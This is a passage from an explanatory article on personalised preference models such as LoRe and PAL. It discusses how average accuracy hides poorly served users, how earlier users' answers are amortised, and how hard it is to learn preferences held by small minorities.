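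Average accuracy hides the problem, because if one user in 20 is at 60 degrees and the model predicts everyone else's choices 90% of the time, the average is still about 89%. Measuring accuracy for each user shows whose choices the model keeps getting wrong, but that includes users who answer carelessly. Asking a few of the questions again later helps to tell them apart, because careless users will often change their answers, while users with unusual but firm preferences will usually repeat them.

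Earlier users provide most of the answers needed to learn the dimensions. In LoRe's simulated test, they each gave 45 answers so that new users could give only nine. Averaged over the test's 1,000 new users, the earlier answers add 45 per new user, but over a million new users they would add almost none. *From Weights to Words* uses language models to find the dimensions instead, at the risk of missing some.

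People whose preferences fall outside the shared directions benefit least from this approach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users beyond its prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes when such users arrive. But a new direction may have thousands of unknown coefficients, and only people who care about it can supply useful answers. If one person in 200 has a certain preference, the 643 earlier users in the PRISM test would include about three such people, with about 12 answers between them. To find 100 of them, a developer would have to recruit about 20,000 users at random, or know about the preference in advance and recruit only people who have it.
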